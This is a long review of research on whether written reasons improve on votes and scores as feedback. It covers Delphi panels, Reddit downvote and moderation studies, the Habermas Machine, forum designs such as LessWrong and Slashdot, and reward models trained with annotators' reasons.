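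No version of the award made people post more. Recipients of awards from the apparently human account were more likely to reply privately if the message had praised their logic or integrity than if they had won a lottery, so they had noticed the reason. Recipients of the bot's lottery award posted less than the control group. That result is weak evidence, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons and did not correct for this, although they had originally planned to.

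The experiment had no group that received an award without a reason, so it cannot show what the reason added. Reasons such as "I like your clear reasoning and logic" are also closer to labelled upvotes than to critique, because they would fit many posts and don't tell the author what to improve.

Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, studied how visible scores affect the discussion as a whole. Reddit lets a community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. The researchers matched 34 programming and data science communities that used this setting with 34 similar ones that didn't. They did not add votes or assign anything at random.

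| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani conclude that visible scores discourage some people from joining in but reward those who make the effort to write code for a stranger. They had also expected hidden scores to produce more extended debate but found no significant difference in words of agreement and disagreement.

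Hiding scores was a fairly mild change, because users could still vote and sort comments by score while the numbers were hidden, and half of the communities that hid scores did so for an hour or less. Moderators had also chosen the setting themselves, and before matching, the communities that hid scores had about twice as many moderators. "Poor" replies included those that moderators deleted, so any difference in moderation that remained after matching could explain part of that result. The study covers only the display of votes and did not test replacing them with reasons.

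### Delphi panels with numbers and with reasons

Researchers have compared numbers and reasons more directly in the Delphi method, which the RAND organization developed in the 1950s for defence forecasting. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Panellists answer a question anonymously, for example by estimating a quantity. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the panellists can then revise their own. These rounds repeat until the answers hardly change, and the facilitator combines the final ones, usually with equal weight. The summary may contain only the group's average or median, or it may include the panellists' reasons.

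Sharing reasons could help a group judge an outlying estimate. Suppose five engineers estimate that a bridge repair will take 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 months. The fifth engineer knows that the steel has to come from abroad. If the facilitator sends back only the median of 12, the other four have no reason to change their estimates, and the fifth may give in and lower the estimate of 30. The group would then agree more but be further from the truth. If the facilitator passes on the point about the steel, the other four can raise their estimates. If the 30 came from misreading the plans, a written reason would let the others see the mistake.

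Sharing numbers without reasons can still help if the people who know least change their answers most. *Three nested randomized controlled trials*, a report on Delphi surveys in medicine, cites some support for this from earlier research, in which people with more expertise changed their opinions less between rounds. If so, a poorly informed panellist who moves towards the median will often be moving towards better-informed colleagues.

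*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, a review by Rowe and Wright, found that Delphi usually did better than other ways of using a group. It did better than combining separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. These counts do not isolate the effect of reasons, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original method.

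An early RAND experiment varied the content of the feedback. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. Giving people individual percentiles, which are more detailed, worked no better than giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly improved accuracy, and people changed more of their answers. But the experimenters supplied the fact and made sure it was relevant, which a panellist's reason may not be.

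Rowe and Wright (1996) made the most direct comparison in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*. They ran Delphi-like procedures with numbers as feedback, with reasons as feedback, and with no feedback. Accuracy rose between rounds in all three, including the one in which people simply answered again. A study that measures accuracy before and after an exchange of reasons will therefore overstate the effect of the reasons unless it includes a group that answers twice without feedback. In their 2001 guide to using Delphi, Rowe and Wright added that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but that the changes they did make tended to be improvements.

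If that pattern is general, reasons may help mainly by stopping people from changing their minds without good cause. The evidence for a general rule is modest, though, and the amount of opinion change is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. When Bolger and colleagues varied the size and diversity of groups, size affected how likely people were to change their opinions but not how much those opinions improved.

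Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts on a real panel reasons alone and others reasons with summary statistics. This tested whether numbers add anything to reasons, while the usual comparison tests whether reasons add anything to numbers. They measured drop-out, opinion change, agreement and how useful the experts found the feedback. They did not measure accuracy, which is hard to measure in real panels because there is often no correct answer to check against.

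A long list of other people's reasons might overwhelm a panel. Belton, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*. In the experiment, 252 people made ten yes-or-no forecasts and saw 6 to 18 other people's answers to each, all with reasons. The median workload rating was 53 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, about the same as for ordinary computer work, and it did not rise significantly with group size. In the largest groups, however, people found the task harder when the reasons were varied than when they repeated the same argument. The experiment shows that people can cope with 18 reasons, but because no group saw answers without reasons, it can't show whether reading them is worth the effort. It also provides little evidence about forum threads with 300 reasons.

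Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists' detailed reasoning is the best feedback to give panels. But in one set of health studies covered by *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, 58.3 per cent fed back only numbers, 39.6 per cent numbers with written material, and 2.1 per cent only written material.

### The Habermas Machine

Delphi panellists have to decide for themselves how to use one another's reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave part of that job to a language model. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 model now several generations old, so its writing doesn't show what current systems can do. The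 experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of written critique from the effects of some other parts of deliberation.

Groups of about five British adults discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took around 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, usually with a justification. The average length was 65 words.
2. The system drafted many possible group statements. A reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked out the most acceptable ones.
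3. The members rated and ranked a short list of these drafts, and a ranked-choice count of their real votes chose the winner.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The system wrote new drafts using the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner.
6. The members ranked the new drafts, and then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

Votes and text have separate jobs here. The rankings select a draft, and the critiques tell the system how to improve it.

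Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people and 1,047 rounds of deliberation, members preferred the revised statement in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of choices. They might have preferred it only because it came later or because they had put work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which came from a version of the system that was not given the critiques. Members ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the critiques had made a difference beyond the effort of writing them.

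This is good evidence that critique can improve a text that a group has to share. It doesn't compare votes with reasons, though, because even the version that ignored the critiques used everyone's written opinion. A version that received only votes might have done much worse, or the opinions might already have supplied most of what the system needed.

The researchers also compared the system's statements with those of human mediators in 75 groups. Members preferred the system's statements in 56 per cent of cases. The human mediators had no critique round, so this comparison does not measure the value of critique.

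The revised statements gave more weight to minority views than the first ones did. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into points along a line between agreement and disagreement. They calculated the weight each statement gave to the minority, where 0 would put it at the majority's position and 1 at the minority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is probably because the first statements suited the majority, so the minority had more to object to. But even if every member of the minority preferred the revised statement, roughly half of the majority must have preferred it too for the total to reach 64 to 68 per cent.

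The weights are approximate because a person's place on the line matched their own rating of the issue only fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). Support for the majority's position grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and support for the minority's in 20 to 26 per cent, so minorities' greater weight in the statement did not mean that they won people over.

Members' opinions moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so that a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one of the three sets, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. A further 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Showing people each other's reasons was therefore not enough to bring them together, at least within an hour.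 Something had to combine the reasons into a proposal, though not necessarily the AI, because opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

A later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population had similar results. On some issues, such as Brexit, opinions did not move. The Habermas Machine sought agreement and did not check facts, so a group with a shared misconception could end up with a well-written version of it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another and, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, may have missed the benefits of meeting in person.

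### Grades beside comments

The members of these groups were criticizing a machine's draft, so none of them had to read a judgment of their own work. A forum author usually sees the score and the comments together, and the score may draw attention away from the comments. The classic evidence is a 1988 classroom experiment in which the psychologist Ruth Butler gave 132 Israeli fifth and sixth graders written comments on their work, grades, or both, and followed them over three sessions. Pupils who received only comments generally showed the most interest and did best on later tasks. The results for pupils who received both were much closer to those for pupils who received only grades.

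Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith found something similar in *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance* (2009). They had 464 college students write and revise an essay, and varied whether the students received detailed comments, a grade or praise. Detailed comments led to much better essays, and worked best without a grade or praise.

Unlike the forum experiments, these experiments compare a verdict alone, written feedback alone, and both together. But a school grade comes from someone with authority over the pupil, and it may feel more final than a score from strangers. A teacher's comments are also harder to ignore than a stranger's. A forum could test whether the effect carries over by hiding the scores of randomly chosen authors until they have had time to read the replies. Reddit already lets moderators hide comment scores for up to a day, but only for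 a whole community at once.

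## Observations of forums: downvotes, explanations and labelled votes

Forum records cover millions of ordinary users over months or years. They also cover users whose posts moderators removed, a penalty that researchers could hardly assign at random. But comments usually attract downvotes for a reason, so if the author of a downvoted comment writes another bad one, the votes may have caused it, or the author may just write bad comments.

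### What downvoted authors do next

Two large studies dealt with this problem in different ways, and both found that users posted more after their comments were badly received. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that these users also wrote worse and voted more harshly on others. *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* (Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, 2026) found that downvoted users wrote in a milder tone. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, places the second paper in the Journal of Marketing Research. An earlier University of Michigan article, *Tuning the tension*, names Marketing Science, where the researchers had submitted the paper at the time.

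Cheng and colleagues studied the complete comment records of four news sites from March 2012 to August 2013, with 42 million comments and about 140 million votes. The sites were CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. To compare equally good comments that were received differently, the researchers trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as an estimate of the text's quality. They then paired each user whose comment was well received with a similar user whose comment was badly received. The two comments had almost the same estimated quality and similar lengths, and the two users had similar posting histories and past shares of upvotes. CNN alone supplied 35,640 pairs.

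The estimated quality of the badly received authors' writing fell over their next three comments, while that of the other authors showed no consistent change. Readers also became harsher than the text seemed to warrant. On CNN, when a badly received author commented again in the same thread, the share of upvotes averaged 48 percentage points below the prediction. Authors posted 30 per cent more often after a bad reception, 20 per cent more often after a good one, and about 15 per cent less often after receiving no votes.

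The main objection is that Cheng and colleagues ran no randomized trial, although the planted-vote experiments show that one was possible. Their matching works only if the model's estimates capture what readers noticed. On 171 comments that people had also rated, the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Suppose an author starts a quarrel with a sarcastic remark in ordinary words. Readers downvote the sarcasm, but the model rates the remark as acceptable. The author's next comments contain open insults, which the model rates lower. The estimated quality would therefore have fallen even without the downvotes.

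Cheng and colleagues answer that quarrels usually stay within one thread, whereas the decline was about as large when authors moved to other threads. Quarrels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but an author who is having a bad week may write worse in every thread.

The study's definition of a bad reception also gives odd results on some sites. Among comments with at least ten votes, it covers the quarter on each site with the lowest share of upvotes. On Breitbart the cutoff was 96 per cent, so a comment that 95 per cent of voters liked counted as badly received. The definition allows for different voting habits between sites, but many of these commenters would not have thought they had been punished.

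Deolankar and colleagues followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 communities (subreddits). To study how often people posted, they relied on people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A user whose karma, the site's public reputation score, falls from 101 to 99 is more likely to notice the loss than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100, though both lose two points. Users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again. They also kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them.

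To study tone, the researchers looked at comments whose scores fell from positive to negative, such as from 1 to minus 1. They compared these with the same user's comments whose scores fell without changing sign, such as from 4 to 2. They used a Google language tool to measure how intense each comment was about its topic. After a score turned negative, users tended to write less intensely about that topic the next time, especially if the original comment had been intense.

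These comparisons have the advantage of not depending on a model's estimate of quality. But they measure the effect of a noticeable loss, and the total effect of downvotes could be different. The result on tone also leaves out anyone who never mentioned the topic again. Comments that cross zero must have started close to it, so the comparison is fair only if the comments that stayed positive were otherwise similar.

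Both sets of findings may be right, since a comment can become milder without becoming better. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much readers would approve of a text, while Deolankar and colleagues measured the strength of its sentiment. The settings differ too. Fong told Dolan that Reddit users kept posting until their karma had recovered. People repairing a public reputation have good reason to be careful. Fong expects similar results on other sites with some kind of reputation. A commenter on LessWrong, in *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, adds that downvoted comments stay as visible as others on some sites but not all.

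Neither study shows whether authors understood the objection. An author who softens their tone is guessing that readers disliked it. If readers had downvoted a factual error, the author may still be repeating it.

A downvote seems to discourage people less than silence. The abstract of Deolankar and colleagues, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Selling Advice*, compares negative feedback with none. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, likewise found that restaurant reviewers who received negative feedback were more likely to stay on their platform than those who received none.

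Few observational studies compare votes with written replies. Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) did so in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, using a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a site that tolerates them, and about 1.2 million posts by the same users. Likes and approving replies were both followed by less toxic posts in the short term. Dislikes and critical replies were rare, so Gab is a poor place to learn whether written criticism works better than a dislike.

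### When a site removes the downvote

If silent downvoters have objections, removing the downvote button might lead them to write those objections instead. Several sites have removed or hidden the button. *Haters Gonna Hate?* (Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) covers a discussion forum that did so, and *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) covers a restaurant review platform. An anonymous, undated draft, *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, covers subreddits whose moderators had hidden the button.

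| Study | Amount of writing afterwards | Tone or content afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Khern-am-nuai and colleagues | More posts and more replies | Average sentiment of replies unchanged, more words about product features |
| Yu and colleagues | Fewer reviews | Higher-quality reviews |
| *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* | 24% fewer comments per post | Less negative and less positive wording, with no clear change in the balance |

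The Reddit draft tested whether critics would comment instead when they couldn't downvote. Its main evidence compares 14,447 posts in 21 subreddits before and after the downvote button disappeared. A broader comparison of 517 subreddits, 209 of which hid the button, found only 2 per cent fewer comments where it was hidden. Both results go against the prediction. The draft suggests that posts without downvotes look less controversial and so attract less discussion, or that voting is a small first step towards writing a comment.

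The forum in *Haters Gonna Hate?* got more replies, and they covered a wider range of topics. But their average sentiment did not become more negative, so Khern-am-nuai and colleagues doubt that users had started to express their dislike in words. Average sentiment is a crude test of this, because a program that looks for emotional words may score a useful objection such as "The battery lasts four hours, not nine" as neutral. Some criticism could therefore have moved into the replies without affecting the average, particularly as users were writing more about product features.

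All three studies compare periods or communities that may have differed in other ways. Yu and colleagues looked for a sudden change around the date the platform disabled downvotes, which helps rule out slow trends but not other events at about the same time. They suggest that some reviewers left because the new system seemed unfair and that those who remained were trying to stand out. On Reddit, hiding the button changed only the subreddit's appearance, so users could still downvote by switching off its custom design. Moderators who hid the button often complained that people were punishing opinions they disliked, while opponents worried about losing a quick way to mark spam and false claims. Some subreddits later brought the button back.

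Removing all votes may be worse than removing downvotes. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, analysed 155 million comments posted in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Human annotators labelled 4,500 comments for features of three kinds of political talk, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. Deliberative talk gives and asks for reasons, civic talk is looser and aims to include people, and demagogic talk reduces complicated issues to a contest between "us" and "them". Discussions were more deliberative and civic in subreddits that had only upvotes or both upvotes and downvotes, and most demagogic in subreddits with no votes.

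People did not give each other more reasons when they could no longer vote. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared nine subreddits that changed their voting design with 46 others, and they describe the result as an association. Moderators may have made the change because discussion was already getting worse. The paper also mentions a field experiment in which hiding downvotes on political subreddits increased the share of commenters who had not commented before.

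### Removed posts, with and without an explanation

Post removals allow a more direct comparison between a verdict alone and a verdict with a reason. Moderators remove about a fifth of all posts on Reddit, and only some of the users who wrote them find out why. All of these users lose their posts, so a difference in what they do next may be due to the explanation. Removal is a heavier penalty than a downvote and comes from someone with authority, but no other forum data comes as close to making this comparison.

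*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. It sorted explanations for post removals by topic and used regression models to relate them to what users did later. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Many of the explanations taught users about the community's norms. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that much of the benefit can come from stock text.

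There are at least three reasons for caution about the main result. First, moderators choose which removals to explain, and they may more often choose users who seem willing to learn. Second, an explanation also tells the author that the post was removed. Reddit can remove a post without notifying its author, so some users in the unexplained group may not have known that they had done anything wrong. A better comparison would notify every author and give only half of them a reason. Third, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) notes, citing the earlier study, that users posted less after receiving an explanation. Someone who posts less has fewer chances to break a rule, so removals could fall even if the posts didn't get better.

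A survey gives a different impression of whether users come back after receiving an explanation. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after a post of theirs was removed. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. People who have just been treated politely may overestimate how soon they will return, so the logs are better evidence of what they did. The survey is more useful as evidence of how many people did not know what they had done wrong.

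Later work on removals mostly agrees. In May 2026 the University of Florida described a study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts earned more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users had received an explanation or guidelines. Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, but the increase suggests that the improvement did not come only from users posting less.

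A result from ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, is less encouraging. Moderators there usually reply to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for an appeal. People who have just broken a rule may behave differently afterwards even if their comment isn't removed. To account for this, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) uses the delay before removal, when some users keep commenting without knowing they are about to be penalized. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but there was no evidence that it improved users' comments in other ways. Explaining a rule may teach people to follow it without making them better at arguing.

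*Who, Why, and How* (2026) covers 11.8 million explained moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and bots sent 86 per cent of the messages. Users complied with the rules more often after moderation by a bot, but bots handled different cases, so this does not show that they explain things better. About 55 per cent of bots' messages concerned problems with the user's account, compared with 15 per cent of messages from moderators' personal accounts. Violations of a rule or of the community's scope accounted for 8 per cent of the bots' messages and 26 per cent of the personal ones. A message about an account problem may teach the user nothing about writing. Every event came with an explanation, so the data cannot be used to compare moderation with and without explanations.

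Public explanations might also help people who have done nothing wrong. Reddit moderators often pin the reason for a removal to the top of the thread, where anyone already taking part can read it. Jhaver and colleagues studied whether these readers learned anything, using records from r/AskReddit and r/science from December 2021 to December 2022. In June 2022, moderators and bots posted 257 explanations in r/AskReddit and 379 in r/science. The researchers counted everyone who had commented in those threads as a bystander, except the users whose posts had been removed. They matched the bystanders with other users of the same community by past activity, karma, removals and choice of words.

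| | r/AskReddit | r/science |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders after matching | 4,842 | 4,890 |
| Comparison users after matching | 146,922 | 176,324 |
| Source of explanations | Bots | Human moderators |
| Change in posting frequency, relative to comparison users | +0.453 | +0.025 |
| Change in comments as a share of all posts and comments | +0.193 | +0.216 |
| Change in share of posts removed | 0.000 | 0.001 |

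Bystanders became more active, and comments made up a larger share of their activity. Jhaver and colleagues think that visible explanations may show people that a community is well run and teach them its norms. But the share of bystanders' posts that moderators removed did not change noticeably, though one would expect it to fall if bystanders had learned the rules. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the offence they saw explained but go on committing others.

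The rise in activity is weaker evidence than it appears. By definition, every bystander was commenting in the community in June 2022, but a comparison user only had to have posted at some point in the preceding six months and might have lost interest by June. Matching on average activity does not fully solve this, since two people can have written the same number of comments over six months even if one stopped in March. The bystanders would then look more active afterwards even if nobody had read the explanations. Some bystanders had commented before the explanation appeared and may never have returned to read it.

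This study also compares seeing an explained removal with not seeing one. No group saw a removal without a reason, so the study provides less evidence about the value of reasons than the work on the penalized users does. Jhaver and colleagues had hoped to include r/politics and r/technology but found no explanations in either, despite their size.

Posting the reason in public can make the author resentful. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the 2019 study on the website of the forum software Discourse, one moderator argued that people hate a public reprimand even more than they hate moderation and may hold a grudge for years. Private messages avoid this, but other users can't learn from them. Another participant wanted every removal to come with a reason that the author could act on, even one picked from a menu. A colleague pointed out that Discourse already told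 authors whether readers had flagged a post as off topic, inappropriate or spam. The reply was that "inappropriate" needed more structure, since an author could read it and still not know what was wrong.

### Second votes, reactions and tick-boxes

Some sites have tried to learn part of a voter's reason without asking for a written explanation. On most forums, a reader who finds a comment careful but mistaken has to express both opinions with one vote. LessWrong separated the two in June 2022 by adding a second vote to comments in all new threads. One vote records overall approval and determines the comment's ranking and its author's karma. The other records agreement or disagreement and affects neither.

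A comment might then score plus 15 for approval and minus 12 for agreement, from which its author can infer that readers were glad to have it but thought it wrong. A single score would hide this. The second vote is especially useful because people may not like to admit that they downvote out of disagreement, as Priestley and Mesoudi suspected of their respondents. But the author still cannot tell which claim readers rejected, and some readers may vote the same way on both out of habit. There is little outcome data, partly because LessWrong added the second vote to every new thread at once and so had no concurrent comparison group.

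LessWrong also began experimenting with reactions in 2022 and introduced a larger set in 2023. Reactions are small labels, such as "changed my mind" and "missed the point", that readers can attach to a whole comment or a selected passage. Selecting a passage shows the author where the problem is, and location made the biggest difference in Xu and colleagues' example of finding a hidden string. If Drake Morrison could have put a "confusing" label on the words "my recommendation" in soycarts's post, soycarts might have found the problem without a written reply. But soycarts would not have learned from the label to move the recommendation to the top. Reactions also show who left them, so leaving one is less safe than voting anonymously.

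Slashdot, a technology news site, has used labelled votes since around the end of the 1990s. It gives some of its regular users a few moderation points at a time. To raise or lower a comment's score, which runs from minus 1 to 5, they choose a label from a list that includes "Insightful", "Informative", "Funny", "Offtopic", "Flamebait" and "Redundant". Readers can then adjust scores by label in their own view, for example by lowering the scores of funny comments. They could not do this with a conventional vote total, because it combines votes for jokes with votes for information. The list also includes "Overrated" and "Underrated", which let a moderator change the score without giving much of a reason.

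Slashdot has better outcome data than most such sites. Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick, in *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), found that users who reviewed the moderators' decisions generally considered them fair. But much of a conversation could be over before the system had identified its best and worst comments, and moderators tended to overlook late comments and those that started with low scores. In *Follow the (Slash)dot* (2005), Lampe and Erik Johnston reported that both moderation and written replies influenced how new users later participated. The papers show that a labelled system can work, but they don't measure how much the labels contribute because neither compares labelled votes with plain ones.

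On Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, the reasons raters give can affect whether a note is shown to the public. Contributors write notes to add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They then tick reasons for their rating, such as good sources or clear language if the note helps, and missing sources, errors or biased wording if it doesn't. Broadly, X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. When enough raters tick the same serious fault, the note needs a higher score to appear. Once a note has been accepted or rejected, its writer can see the reasons that raters ticked most often.

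This recovers the criterion in a form that a computer can add up, and X publishes the ratings for anyone to analyse. Most research on the system has measured whether notes are accurate or slow the spread of false posts, which is little evidence of whether note writers improve after seeing the reasons. The ticks also may not always give the rater's real reason. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied an early version of the system in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022) and found that users' political leanings predicted their judgements far better than the content did. A rater who dislikes a note's politics can easily tick "unreliable sources", and the writer may then waste time looking for better ones.

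A fixed list of faults can include only those its designers thought of. It works best where posts tend to go wrong in a few familiar ways, as fact-checks often do. It works less well for an essay on ethics, which can fail in ways nobody would have thought to list.

### The dispute over compulsory explanations

soycarts's proposal is one of many that would require a reason with every downvote. People who make such proposals often argue that voters would think twice if they had to defend themselves. LessWrong's moderators have replied that people would largely stop downvoting. They do not have to believe that explanations are worthless to say this. Their point is that the explanations mostly wouldn't arrive.

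Losing downvotes would make the ranking worse for everyone who relies on it. Suppose 30 readers like post A and 20 dislike it, while 25 like post B and one dislikes it. If they all vote and each vote counts for one point, A scores plus 10 and B scores plus 24. Now suppose the site requires a reason for downvotes only, and 18 of A's critics and B's single critic don't vote as a result. A's author gets two explanations, but A rises to plus 28 and B to plus 25, so A ranks first even though 20 of its 50 readers disliked it.

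No large forum seems to have tested a rule requiring an explanation for each downvote in a controlled trial, so it is unknown how many critics would give up rather than explain. Studies of sites without a downvote provide little evidence that people who can't downvote would write down their objections instead. But requiring an explanation is a milder change than removing the downvote, because critics can still vote if they write a sentence.

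Stack Overflow's users have argued for most of the site's existence about whether downvoters should have to explain themselves, and the site has consistently declined to make comments compulsory. Defenders of this policy on Meta, the site for discussing Stack Overflow's rules, usually argue that votes are meant to show later readers which answers to trust, and that they do so whether or not the author learns anything. They also warn that compulsory comments would lead to empty comments and retaliation against critics, and they ask why people should have to justify downvoting a wrong answer but not upvoting it.

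These objections apply less to a short menu of reasons. Choosing "factual error" takes a second or two and can stay anonymous. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* also gives some evidence that a standard explanation can help, since messages from bots did about as well there as messages from people. But the bots were explaining removals under fixed rules, and a downvoter may object to something that no rule covers. iFixit, a site for repair advice, attaches the words "this didn't help me" to its downvote. Its staff said in *Update to Downvote mechanics* that reasons attached to votes "would be ideal" but that they could not build this soon. Instead, they cut the author's penalty for a downvote from six reputation points to two.

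Stack Overflow requires a reason for closing a question, which is a stronger sanction than a downvote because it stops anyone from answering. Users who vote to close a question choose the reason from a list, for example that it duplicates an earlier question or lacks detail. The author sees the reason and can edit the question to have it reopened. Closing a question takes far fewer votes than ranking a page, so requiring reasons adds less work across the site. The author also has more to gain from knowing what to fix.

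## Training experiments: preference labels with written reasons

Researchers who study forums can rarely isolate the effect of giving a reason, because moderators choose which removals to explain. This is easier in AI training, where a researcher can train two copies of a model on the same preference labels, one with written reasons and one without.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem that a reason should solve. A robot arm has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every training comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by learning to score either size or redness. If it learns redness, nobody will notice until the robot has to choose between a large blue box and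 a small red one.

Redness is a spurious feature here because it accompanies the preferred choice but is not why the annotator preferred it. More comparisons of the same kind don't help much, since either size or colour could explain each one. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would show which mattered, even without a written reason. But the developer would have to suspect colour first, and real scenes also differ in lighting, background, position and much else. If the annotator writes "because the box is larger", nobody has to list the features that don't matter.

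### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, represents everything as lists of numbers of equal length, called embeddings. A language model that stays fixed during training converts the task description into one list, θ, and the annotator's reason into another, ψ. A trainable network converts the robot's recorded movement into a third, φ. To score a movement, the method multiplies φ and θ number by number and adds up the results:

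r = φ · θ

An embedding can also be pictured as an arrow. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason's arrow and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ  and  φ_across = φ − φ_along

The score then splits in the same way, into φ_along · θ and φ_across · θ.

A made-up example with only two numbers per list shows why this is useful. Suppose the reason is (1, 0) and the task is (0.8, 0.6). The network currently assigns (1, 3) to the large red box and (0.5, 0) to the small blue box, where the first number reflects size and the second reflects colour.

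| | Score along the reason | Score across it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red box | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Small blue box | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The Bradley–Terry model converts the total gap of 2.2 into a probability of 0.90 that the annotator prefers the large red box. Ordinary training has little left to correct, although most of the gap comes from colour. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box scores 0.8 and the small red one 2.2, so the model picks the wrong box.

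ReCouPLe trains the network with three losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The first applies the Bradley–Terry formula only to the score along the reason. The gap there is 0.4, which gives a probability of only 0.60, so training widens the gap due to size. The second is the square of the gap across the reason, here 1.8² or 3.24, and it pushes the gap due to colour towards zero. A looser version only requires the gap along the reason to be larger than the gap across it. The third applies when the part along the reason makes up too much of the score, to stop the network from moving the whole score there.

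The words "the cube is larger" give the network a direction but don't show it what a larger cube looks like, so it could still satisfy the first loss by encoding redness along that direction. A second task makes this harder. In the experiments, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, but the written reason was the same for both tasks. Size can explain the preferences in both tasks, while redness can explain only one. A model trained on labels alone can still learn "red for picking, blue for placing", because its score also depends on the task description.

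### Accuracy when the colours swap

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons per task from a robot simulator. They then tested the models with the colours swapped, so that the test cases differed systematically from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). The results for the picking task are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy with the original colours | Accuracy with swapped colours |
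|---|---|---|
| Labels only, picking task alone | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Labels only, picking and placing | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Reasons added naively, both tasks | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Full method, both tasks | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Full method, reasons on a quarter of labels | – | 0.78 |

The fairest comparison is between the naive version, which scored 0.60, and the version that used the reasons to exclude other explanations, which scored 0.82, because both trained on two tasks. The naive version also learned to rank the preferred movement higher in the reason's direction, but this gained only two points and didn't stop colour from influencing the final score. The looser version of the second loss reached only 0.63, so the result depends heavily on the details of that loss.

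The problem was worse when the models worked from camera images. With labels from the picking task alone, accuracy on swapped colours was 0.17, so the model relied on colour. The full method reached 0.71 with two tasks and 0.96 with four.

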